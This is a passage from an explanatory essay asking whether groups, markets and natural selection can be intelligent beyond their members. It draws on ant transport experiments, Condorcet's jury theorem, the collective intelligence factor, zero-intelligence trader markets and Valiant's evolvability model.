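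However, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* presents evidence that single ants can compare nests directly. According to the same paper, a worker rarely makes such decisions away from her colony, so an ant tested alone in a laboratory may be at an unusual disadvantage. When two nests differed only slightly, colonies chose the better one more often than single ants did, but when the difference was large, single ants did better. Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues explained both results by positive feedback. Recruits bring more recruits, which magnifies a slight difference in quality but can also commit the colony to a poor nest that a few ants happened to find early.

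Colonies therefore pass the test for some choices and fail it for others. Where they pass, their advantage is mostly that they avoid errors. A single ant can choose between two nests, but a colony can still do so in conditions where a single ant fails.

### Moving a load through two slits

A puzzle about carrying furniture gives stronger evidence of a new ability. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave longhorn crazy ants and people the same problem at different scales. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pushing the long end of the T through the first slit is the obvious first move, but it doesn't work. The ants took the load for food and tried to drag it to their nest. According to *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), a press release from the Weizmann Institute, where the laboratory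 is based, the ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80. People worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26.

The researchers made the load and the chambers larger for larger groups, so a single ant had a T that she could move. Strength therefore doesn't explain the result. Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives approximate success rates:

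| Who moved the load | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half eventually succeeded |
| About 80 ants | All eventually succeeded |
| One person | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| A group that could not talk or gesture | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| A group that could talk | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a group of seven, each newcomer jerks the load about, but in a group of 80, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps going until it meets a wall, then slides along it to an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence the group's short-term memory. Simulated ants that followed these rules, with no information about the puzzle's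 shape, closely matched the real ants' performance.

Calling the ants' persistence "memory" may be too generous, since a heavy flywheel also keeps turning in the same direction and nobody says that it remembers. But the ants' persistence comes from how they respond to one another, not from the weight of the load, and it stops the group from repeating useless moves, as memory does for a person in a maze. Averaging doesn't explain everything that such groups do, either. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that when an obstacle blocks the way to the nest, the group swings the load from side to side until it gets around, which a group that merely averaged its members' pulls towards the nest would not do.

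Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, told CORDIS in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that the collective method alone would leave a load stuck in dead ends, and that single ants with a better sense of direction free it. Even so, the ants are the clearest example in the insect studies of a group that is intelligent beyond its members. Large groups always solved a puzzle that almost no single ant could solve, although no ant in the group worked out the solution.

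People who could not talk, by contrast, did worse together than alone, because they quickly agreed on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Force meters in the handles suggested that the first few people to pull set the direction and everyone else went along. Groups that could talk needed slightly fewer attempts than individuals but spent a long time discussing. Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes their performance as similar to that of an average member and worse than that of the best one. Even so, the best ant groups beat only the worst human solvers, and Feinerman says in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does.

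### The circular mill

The habit of following others can also kill ants. Army ants are nearly blind and navigate by following the scent that other ants leave on the ground. If rain or an obstacle cuts a party off from the main column, the ants at the front may come across the trail of those at the back and follow it. The party then walks in a circle, and every lap strengthens the scent. The naturalist William Beebe described one such circle in Guyana that was about 1,200 feet around. Each lap took an ant two and a half hours, and the ants kept walking for two days, by which time most had died.

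A person watching would see at once that the army ants are walking in a circle, but neither the individual ants nor the column can detect it. The crazy ants got past their obstacle because their persistence suited the shape of the maze and because individual ants sometimes pulled in another direction. In the army ants' mill, more followers only make the trail stronger. A group can therefore have less sense than its members, since an ant that wandered off alone would at least leave the circle.

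### Majority votes

Human groups have a much simpler way to be right more often than their members. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a jury is to reach the correct verdict by majority. Suppose that 11 voters must answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if at least six voters are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

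*C*(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*)

where *C*(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from 11.

| Voters who are right | Chance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 22.1% |
| 7 | 23.6% |
| 8 | 17.7% |
| 9 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 11 | 0.4% |

These add up to about 75 per cent, so the majority is right considerably more often than any of its members. With 101 voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

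The gain from majority voting depends on voters being right more often than not and judging independently. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right just 25 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. If all 11 copy the same newspaper, they are only as reliable as the newspaper. If they all copy it on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, and each voter and the newspaper are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Bee scouts preserve some independence because each inspects a site before she dances for it, which prevents one scout's error from spreading through the swarm.

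*Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information* notes that biologists typically explain the better decisions of larger animal groups by pooling of this kind. It is aggregation, though, and not a further intelligence. Every voter already answers the same question as the jury, and the count only cancels some of their errors. A single voter who was right 80 per cent of the time would do better than all 11. Eleven cheap thermometers with independent faults also give a better reading together than separately, and nobody thinks that the average is clever. The ants with different standards do something more, because the colony's ranking answers a question that none of them had answered. (Some economists credit markets with a similar feat.)

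### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical technique called factor analysis to summarise this tendency as a single score, which they call *g*, for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have something similar. In two studies, they gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, various tasks to do together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and the researchers named the common factor *c*. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, *c* accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, which is within the 30 to 50 per cent typical of *g*.

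The factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members, which suggested that intelligent members alone do not make a group intelligent. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took fairly equal turns to speak.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017) and argued that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. Credé said in the World Economic Forum article *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that a single factor can't predict how a team does, because leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect it. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

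Two large reviews published in 2021 left different impressions. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, among them Woolley and her original co-author Thomas Malone, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They concluded that the factor, *c*, is robust and that how a group works together predicts it better than the members' skill does. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester examined how well *c* predicts performance on a separate task. Across 857 groups they found a correlation of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which means that *c* accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Members' own intelligence predicted even less, with a correlation of 0.06, but that figure comes from only five samples, and Rowe and colleagues warned that it was too early to declare *c* the better predictor.

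The factor may also depend on the kind of task. *High-performing teams* (2024) cites a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but several factors for tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflict. If so, *c* is much less general than its name implies. Results for online groups also conflict. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, reports that their performance depends more on the task and on how the group communicates than on its members' intelligence.

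Even if Woolley and her colleagues are entirely right, the factor *c* would show only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that any group can do what its members cannot. A group could have the highest *c* in the study and still do worse on every task than its best member would alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on *c* and research on synergy, a group's gain over its members, as separate traditions. Only synergy is relevant to whether a group can do what its members cannot.

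Human groups surely achieve things that no member could. No engineer could design an airliner alone, and probably none of those who work on one understands all of it. But an engineer thinks through each part, and others plan how the parts will fit together, whereas no ant plans anything in the maze. An airliner is therefore better evidence of what people can do by dividing up their thinking than of thinking that happens outside anyone's head.

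### Attitudes that the members do not share

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* that a group can nevertheless have attitudes of its own. Their argument starts from a puzzle about courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, and the law makes him liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
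|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. Most judges find that there was a contract, and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find that he isn't liable.

A different voting rule will not remove the difficulty. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three modest conditions: it accepts any consistent opinions its members might hold, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question.

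A court that wants to be consistent can't always follow the majority of its judges on every question. It could, for example, vote only on the contract and the breach and then draw the conclusion that follows. It would find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. The court's view on liability therefore doesn't follow from its members' views on liability. A group's views can also move further from its members' views over time. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in one month not to raise taxes and in another to spend more on defence. When it later votes on other spending, it may have to reject what most of its members now want in order to keep its earlier promises. Predicting what the party will do then requires looking at its record as well as its members' present wishes.

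An individualist, someone who thinks that only individual people have beliefs, can reply that this gap comes from looking only at the judges' opinions on liability. The court's verdict follows from their opinions on the other two questions, together with a rule that people adopted for their own reasons. Somebody who knew those opinions and the rule could predict every verdict without mentioning what the court believes.

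List and Pettit accept that facts about the members fix the facts about the group. But they argue that, in practice, an observer still needs to refer to the group's attitudes, because countless different combinations of individual opinions would lead a large organisation to the same position. Dennett argues similarly that imagined Martians could predict a stockbroker's every movement and still miss the pattern in those movements. The argument is stronger for a multinational company than for a panel of three judges, because an observer can list the judges' opinions in a small table.

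Whichever side of that dispute is right, holding a view of its own does not show that a group can do anything its members can't. If the court finds the defendant liable, it holds a view that most of its judges reject, but any of the three could have combined the two majority findings and reached the same verdict.

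## Is a market intelligent, or only efficient?

Unlike a jury or a court, a market is not given a question to answer, and most traders think only about their own purchases and sales. Many economists nevertheless believe that markets solve a problem no trader could solve alone. If they are right, a market may be another group with intelligence beyond that of its members.

### Hayek's argument about prices

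In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can use its resources well when nobody knows all the relevant facts. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date. For example, a shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows of an idle machine. Hayek thought no central office could collect this knowledge in the form of statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.

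He argued that prices solve the problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A firm that makes cans doesn't need to know which happened, because the higher price is reason enough to use less tin or switch to another material. The price of that material may then rise too, which affects people who have never bought tin. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

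Hayek claimed that this process reaches the solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached, though he did not claim that such a mind exists. In his account, nobody surveys the whole market, but people's limited fields of view overlap enough for information to spread. He thought it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications. Few people would call a telephone network intelligent, but a price also combines a great many messages into one number.

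Hayek also conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect. He was arguing against central planning, so he only needed to show that markets use scattered knowledge better than a planning board could.

### A small market

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7, and each wants to trade one unit. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price affects only how the two share it. The greatest possible total gain is 10, which the traders achieve if the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 5. A price of 6.50 would produce this result, because it is too high for the buyer at 6 and too low for the seller at 7. Economists measure allocative efficiency as the gain traders achieve divided by the greatest possible gain.

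Now suppose somebody pairs buyers with sellers at random, and all six trade. The total gain is 24 − 15 = 9 whatever the pairing, so the market is 90 per cent efficient without anybody thinking. Efficiency is this high because the last buyer's value is only slightly below the last seller's cost. If their value and cost were 1 and 9 instead of 6 and 7, the greatest possible gain would still be 10, but random pairing would yield only 2. The table shows the average gain over all six possible pairings.

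| | Values 10, 8, 6 and costs 3, 5, 7 | Values 10, 8, 1 and costs 3, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody trades | 9 | 2 |
| Traders refuse to make a loss | 9.3 | 7 |
| Those who refused can look for other partners | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Greatest possible gain | 10 | 10 |

In the harder market, most of the improvement comes from letting people refuse a bad trade and try again. Neither takes much intelligence.

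### Traders that bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how far a market's efficiency depends on its traders by replacing people with programs that bid at random. Each market had 12 traders, according to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012). Buyers had a value for each unit and sellers had a cost, but no trader had access to another's figures. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an offer.

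Some of the programs picked prices at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200. Others also picked at random, but buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than its cost. None of the programs remembered or learned anything. Graduate business students traded under the same rules, and Gode and Sunder compared all three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand.

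Markets of students and markets of constrained random programs were both close to 99 per cent efficient. Markets of unconstrained programs were no more than about 90 per cent efficient, and their prices did not settle.

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the constrained strategy took one line of code. Students in his course on program trading had asked him for a program to compete against, so he and Gode wrote one. They were so surprised by what it produced that they spent months looking for errors, and found many bugs but none that changed the result.

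Sunder attributes the efficiency mainly to the rules of the auction. Two of them do much of the work: traders must honour their bids, and higher bids take priority. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit. One buyer values it at 1, and a great many rivals value it at some smaller amount *v*. Each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value. With so many rivals, the highest rival bid will be almost exactly *v*, so the buyer who values the unit most loses it with probability *v*. Society then loses the difference in value, 1 − *v*. The expected loss is

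*v* × (1 − *v*)

which is never more than a quarter. If the rivals value the unit at 0.1, they win only one time in ten, though each such win wastes 0.9. If they value it at 0.9, they win nine times in ten but waste only 0.1. The expected loss is 0.09 in both cases, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *v* is one half. Efficiency is therefore at least 75 per cent, which is the minimum that Sunder gives for these two rules. He puts it at 81 per cent when sellers make offers as well. If the seller instead picked a buyer by lot, efficiency could fall almost to zero.

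### Criticism of the experiment

Random traders' prices were less impressive than their efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that their average prices can be far from the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand, when supply and demand are not roughly symmetrical. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers, every seller's cost is 50 and every buyer's value is 150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. But random sellers ask for anything from 50 to 200, so the average price must be above 50. Cliff and Bruten came much closer to human results with programs that use a little learning to adjust the profit they aim for.

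In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that prices did not converge even in the original kind of market. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs with a simple learning rule.

They also object to the claim that Gode and Sunder's programs merely stayed within a budget. A budget limits a buyer to the money she has, and a market can enforce that. The programs were instead limited to what the unit was worth to the buyer, which a market organiser does not know and has no reason to enforce. So by never accepting a loss, the programs showed a little rationality of their own. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly finds more rationality in them than earlier writers had supposed.

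The programs also had hidden help from a rule that cancelled all existing bids and offers after every trade, so they kept drawing new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without this repeated drawing, avoiding losses is not enough to make a continuous double auction efficient. Learning then sharply improves efficiency, whereas in the original set-up it slightly reduces it.

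### Intelligence in the rules

Sunder concludes that a certain kind of intelligence appears to be "embedded in the rules and structure of markets". He means the ability of markets to extract the gains from trade. One could equally conclude that extracting those gains takes no intelligence.

In Sunder's favour, the auction determines who should trade with whom, which none of its traders could do alone because each knows only their own figures. But an auction that gives priority to the highest bid is largely sorting numbers, and Wang used a sorting program as an example of something most people would not call intelligent. The auction may also work well because people developed good rules for it. A child can get the right answers from a multiplication table because somebody else worked them out, not because the table is intelligent.

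Efficiency is a poor measure of intelligence, since business students and random programs scored nearly the same on it. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that smarter simulated traders do not necessarily make a market more efficient.

Rules also explain a good deal about real exchanges. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, compared a model of random orders with data from the London Stock Exchange. According to Ladley, the model accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Many exchanges also keep unfilled orders in a book, which Ladley describes as a form of memory that steadies prices. The book is a little like the slime mold's trail, since both are external records of earlier actions that affect later ones.

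However, the simulations leave out most of what interested Hayek. The programs start with a list of values and costs, whereas Hayek's shipper has to discover that a steamer has empty space. Hayek thought that goods keep flowing because people constantly make deliberate adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. The random traders show that allocating known goods among known wants can take very little intelligence, but not that an economy could discover new goods or suppliers through random choices, which people in real markets do by thinking.

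### Pooling information

A market can also combine scattered evidence about a fact. In the 1980s Sunder and the economist Charles Plott ran laboratory markets in an asset whose value depended on which of three events had occurred. Some traders knew that one of the events had not occurred, and the rest knew that another had not. No trader could tell alone which event had occurred, but their combined information was enough to identify it. In some versions, prices moved close to the correct value. They did not when the only asset was worth different amounts to different traders.

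Sunder also describes simulated asset markets whose traders judged imperfect evidence by biased rules of thumb. Prices reached the equilibrium that theory predicts for traders who infer the correct probabilities from the evidence. The auction compensated for a bias that none of the traders had corrected.

Prediction markets apply the same idea to future events. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a candidate wins an election. If it trades at 60 cents, people can read the price as a 60 per cent chance of victory. Anyone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects to gain by buying, and their purchases push the price up. In the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the final vote than opinion polls were about three-quarters of the time.

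That comparison overstates the markets' advantage, because a poll measures how people would vote today, not how they will vote in November. Adjusting the polls statistically removes much of the advantage. In forecasting tournaments, averages that give more weight to forecasters with good records have also matched or beaten markets. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, the betting site Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60 per cent chance, while well-known statistical models put it near 50. Trump won, but one result is weak evidence that 60 was the better estimate.

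### Bubbles and cascades

Markets can also get prices badly wrong when the facts are simple. Ladley describes laboratory markets where traders buy and sell an asset that pays a dividend after each period. At the end, the experimenter buys the asset back at a price fixed in advance. Suppose the dividend is 1 in each of ten periods and the buyback price is zero. The asset is then worth 10 at the start, 5 halfway through and 1 just before the last dividend. Prices in such experiments often rise well above the asset's true value and then crash below it towards the end.

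Economists reproduced this pattern with simulated traders almost as simple as Gode and Sunder's. The new traders' bids were partly random and partly anchored, and they became less likely to buy as time passed. Such simulations show that very simple traders can produce bubbles as well as efficient markets, and that a bubble doesn't require much foolishness.

In a cascade, people copy each other's decisions and ignore their own evidence. Suppose many investors each have a private clue about whether a share is worth buying, and each clue is right 60 per cent of the time. They decide in turn and can see earlier decisions but not earlier clues. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if her own clue is bad, because two good clues outweigh one bad one. Everybody after her is in the same position, so their decisions add no new information. The first two clues are both wrong 16 per cent of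 the time (0.4 × 0.4), and when both wrongly favour buying, every later investor may repeat the mistake. With independent votes, by contrast, Condorcet's majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

A changing price makes such cascades less likely. Each purchase makes the share more expensive, so an investor with a bad clue eventually has a reason to sell. But this doesn't work if too few people are willing to act on what they know.

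### Equilibrium can be too hard to compute

In the small market above, anybody with the six figures could find the right price in a minute. A whole economy is harder because every price affects the demand for other goods. When tin becomes more expensive, people buy more aluminium. Making that aluminium takes more electricity, which changes the price of heating. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. Economists have proved that one exists under certain assumptions, but the proof does not necessarily provide a practical way to find it.

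Textbooks often describe an imaginary auctioneer who raises the price of whatever is scarce and lowers the price of whatever is in surplus until supply matches demand for every good. Sunder cites a 1960 proof by Herbert Scarf that even a simple economy may never reach equilibrium this way. Computer scientists later proved that, for some kinds of economy, finding even an approximate equilibrium belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If each extra good doubled the work, going from ten goods to sixty would raise the number of steps from about a thousand to more than a billion billion.

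A market consists of people and machines, so it has no obvious way to solve problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time. If finding an economy's equilibrium is such a problem, it would be surprising if traders regularly found it. They may settle for something less, as a soap film can form a network that is short but not the shortest possible.

The result concerns the worst cases, however, and real economies may be easier. Equilibrium is much easier to compute when all goods are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one increases demand for the others. Markets may also succeed at an easier task. Sunder reports that random traders nearly always reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They can get there by accepting one beneficial trade after another, without first finding the equilibrium prices.

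The intractability of the economist's equations counts against the claim that markets solve them, but much less against Hayek, who claimed only that people's adjustments go in the right direction.

### Whose goal is efficiency?

A thermostat has a dial that represents the temperature it restores. A market has nothing similar for efficiency. Buyers want to pay less and sellers want to receive more, and none of them is trying to make the total gain as large as possible. Economists chose that total as a yardstick. (Some markets do have designers who aim at efficiency, such as governments that auction radio frequencies, but then the goal is the designers'.)

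Allocative efficiency also leaves out much that people care about. It measures what buyers are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. If a hungry man can pay only 1 for a loaf and a rich woman will pay 2 for it to feed her ducks, the efficient result is that she gets the loaf. Sunder notes that the measure ignores how the gains are distributed. Gode and Sunder did measure how far traders' profits were from the theoretical ones, and people had a slight advantage over the random programs. People's profits tended to move closer to the theoretical figures from day to day, while the programs' did not.

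Prices also leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose that in the first small market, every unit sold causes 4 worth of smoke damage to the neighbours. The trade between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 5 is then a mistake, because it gains them 3 and costs the neighbours 4. But the price of 6.50 does not reflect the smoke, so the trade goes ahead. This market counts as perfectly efficient only because the economist's usual measure leaves out the neighbours' losses.

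One can still describe a market as if its goal were efficiency, since trade often moves back towards efficiency after a mine closes or a harvest fails. But the same behaviour fits other goals about as well, such as making money for people who already own things.

### Markets, bureaucracies and large AI models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, build on Hayek's account of prices but do not treat a market as an agent. They class markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which people use to coordinate their knowledge and decisions. Each produces what they call a lossy summary, which leaves out too much for anyone to recover the original. The price of tin rises by the same amount whether a mine has closed or a factory has opened, and a national income figure does not show who earned what.

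They argue that large AI models belong in the same group. A language model is a statistical summary of a huge body of human writing that people can use to rearrange that writing in new ways. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

Summaries can mislead people who rely on them. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building.

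Minds leave out detail just as markets do, since a person's memory of a novel is also a lossy summary, so this does not distinguish the two. The stronger part of the argument concerns the ability of people and other animals to perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas about it, and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues hold that social technologies transmit and organise the results of these abilities but would be useless without individuals who have them.

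Much of what seems intelligent in a market is already present in the people who trade there, and fairly simple rules can explain much of the rest. A defender of market intelligence could reply that a brain also depends on its parts, but traders, unlike neurons, have plans and beliefs about the price of tin.

The comparison is easier to dispute for AI. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on the 2025 article, calls it a "category error" to think that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. But a price has no effect until somebody decides to buy or sell, whereas a program that contains a large model can be set up to act on the model's output without a person's decision. Someone could therefore accept the argument about markets and still reject it for some AI systems.

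## Is natural selection an intelligent process?

Biologists often quote the chemist Leslie Orgel's rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are." Many engineers act as though he were right. George de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from burrs that stuck to his dog, and Japanese engineers modelled the nose of a bullet train on a kingfisher's beak. Others use the process of evolution itself. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for improving enzymes this way. She introduced random mutations into their genes, tested the results, kept the best and repeated, so she didn't need to know beforehand which changes would help.

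A useful design doesn't prove that an intelligent process produced it, however. The architect Frei Otto used soap films to find shapes for lightweight roofs, and nobody thinks the films are clever. The case for selection would be better if selection resembled something that intelligent beings do, and the usual candidate is learning. (Trewavas's definition, with its limit to one lifetime, excludes selection from the start.)

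### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose a population contains three types of organism that breed true, and a type's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave. The replicator equation, a basic model of selection, gives each type's share of the next generation:

new frequency = old frequency × fitness / mean fitness

| Type | Old frequency | Fitness | Frequency × fitness | New frequency |
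|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 1.7, which is the mean fitness. After another generation the frequencies are 0.14, 0.34 and 0.51, and eventually almost every organism is of type C.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

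new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose somebody holds one of three bags, in which 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the marbles are red. She starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three bags, then draws a red marble. Her new probabilities should be 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35, the same as in the table.

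Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes from this match that natural selection is itself a process of inference, and so minds are not the only things that infer. But the same arithmetic describes the growth of investments, which infer nothing. If somebody puts £50, £30 and £20 into three investments that pay back one, two and three times the stake, the investments' shares of the total also become 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) makes the general point that many processes of proportional growth follow the replicator equation without being Bayesian inference.

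The likeness is also incomplete. According to *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Bayesian inference is only a special case of the replicator equation. A type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of one hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the others are. The simple equation also leaves out mutation, so it describes how selection sorts existing types but not where new ones come from. According to *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), the Bayesian analogy has so far provided "little more than a match of labels".

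### Valiant's theory of evolution as restricted learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, used learning theory to work out which mechanisms selection can find in a reasonable time. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) describes a model in which an organism faces conditions that may be present or absent, such as a cell making a certain protein. Every combination of conditions has a best response. The organism follows a rule, which scores +1 when it gives the best response and −1 when it doesn't. The rule's performance is its average score. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of slightly different rules. Selection keeps one that performs noticeably better or, if there is none, one that performs about as well.

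Suppose the best rule is to make an enzyme only when conditions 1 and 4 are both present, and each condition is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism that always makes the enzyme is right a quarter of the time, so it scores −0.5. A mutant that makes it only when condition 1 is present is right three-quarters of the time and scores 0.5. A mutant that also requires condition 4 scores 1. Each step raises the score, so selection can proceed by small changes. Valiant proved that selection can find any rule of this kind, from any starting point, when all combinations of conditions are equally common. The number of generations grows only a little faster than the number of conditions.

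Now suppose the best rule is to make the enzyme when an odd number of conditions 1, 3 and 4 are present. An organism that counts only conditions 1 and 3 is right half the time, and so is one that counts the wrong conditions. Among rules that count conditions in this way, only the correct one beats chance, so selection can't favor a rule for being nearly correct. With 50 conditions, there are more than a million billion sets an organism might count. Valiant showed that selection would need an enormous population or an enormous number of generations.

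Yet a learner who can examine individual cases solves this problem easily, because each case eliminates about half of the remaining sets. Selection in Valiant's model cannot use individual cases, because organisms survive or die according to the total effect of all their responses, much as a pupil who receives only a total mark cannot tell which answers to correct.

Valiant concluded that evolution is a form of learning, but a more restricted one than computers and animals can use. He suggested that complex mechanisms evolve in stages, with the outputs of simple rules serving as conditions for later rules. Selection must be able to produce each stage, and he attributed this ability to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and the results of earlier stages.

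Fidalgo and Ye ran the model on a computer in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) and confirmed that rules like the first one evolve and rules like the second don't. They also found that evolution depended heavily on neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, to get past points where no small change was an improvement. Some rules that evolved when all combinations of conditions were equally common had more trouble evolving when some combinations were more common than others.

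### Can evolved development generalise?

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can acquire knowledge from the past and use it to direct future changes, and that this might explain its "apparently intelligent designs". Similarly, a child who has learned to add can work out 47 + 38 without having seen that sum before.

The simulations behind the proposal involve no foresight, although the proposal seems to require it. They rely on the fact that a mutation's effect depends on how the organism develops. If selection alters development, it also alters which new forms later mutations tend to produce.

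In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune, Watson and colleagues (2017) simulated insect-like creatures with four body parts. Each part had two useful states, such as front wings present or absent, and the researchers chose eight combinations as a family of body patterns. A network of genes that regulate one another turned each embryo into an adult. The environment favoured only three patterns from the family, one at a time, and switched between them at regular intervals. Afterwards, the researchers started development from random embryos to see which adults the evolved network produced.

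| Environment | Patterns the network came to produce |
|---|---|
| Switched every 2 generations | One compromise that had never been favoured |
| Switched every 40,000 generations | The three past patterns and, less often, three others from the family |
| Switched every 4 million generations | Only the first pattern |
| Switched every 20,000 generations, with a cost for each connection between genes | All eight patterns in the family |

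The penalty on connections mattered because it removed unnecessary ones. If two body parts happened to appear together in the three past patterns, a richly connected network would record the coincidence and keep producing them together. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting, and they often prevent it by penalising complicated models. In the simulation without the penalty, the network's match to the three past patterns kept improving, but its match to the whole family improved at first and then got worse.

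The researchers built the family from interchangeable parts, so the future conveniently resembled the past. They also had to choose the penalty well, because too high a penalty prevented the network from retaining anything useful. Neither point is a special weakness of evolution, since every learner relies on some regularity in the world. It is harder to say what did the learning. The principle of selection stayed the same throughout, and only the inherited network changed. So if anything here learns, it is the lineage as a whole, just as the thermostat and boiler together, rather than the switch on the wall, heat the room.

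The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016) goes further, suggesting that when small steps turn out to be enough to produce an eye, we might conclude that evolution was "very smart" to have found building blocks that made the task easy. Valiant's "serendipitous" suggests instead that lineages that happened to have good building blocks could evolve further, and that the living world consists largely of their descendants.

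### Bacteria that evolved to mutate usefully

Biologists have since seen something similar in living organisms. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternate between two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other doesn't. Every switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the researchers discarded it and replaced it with a copy of a successful one.

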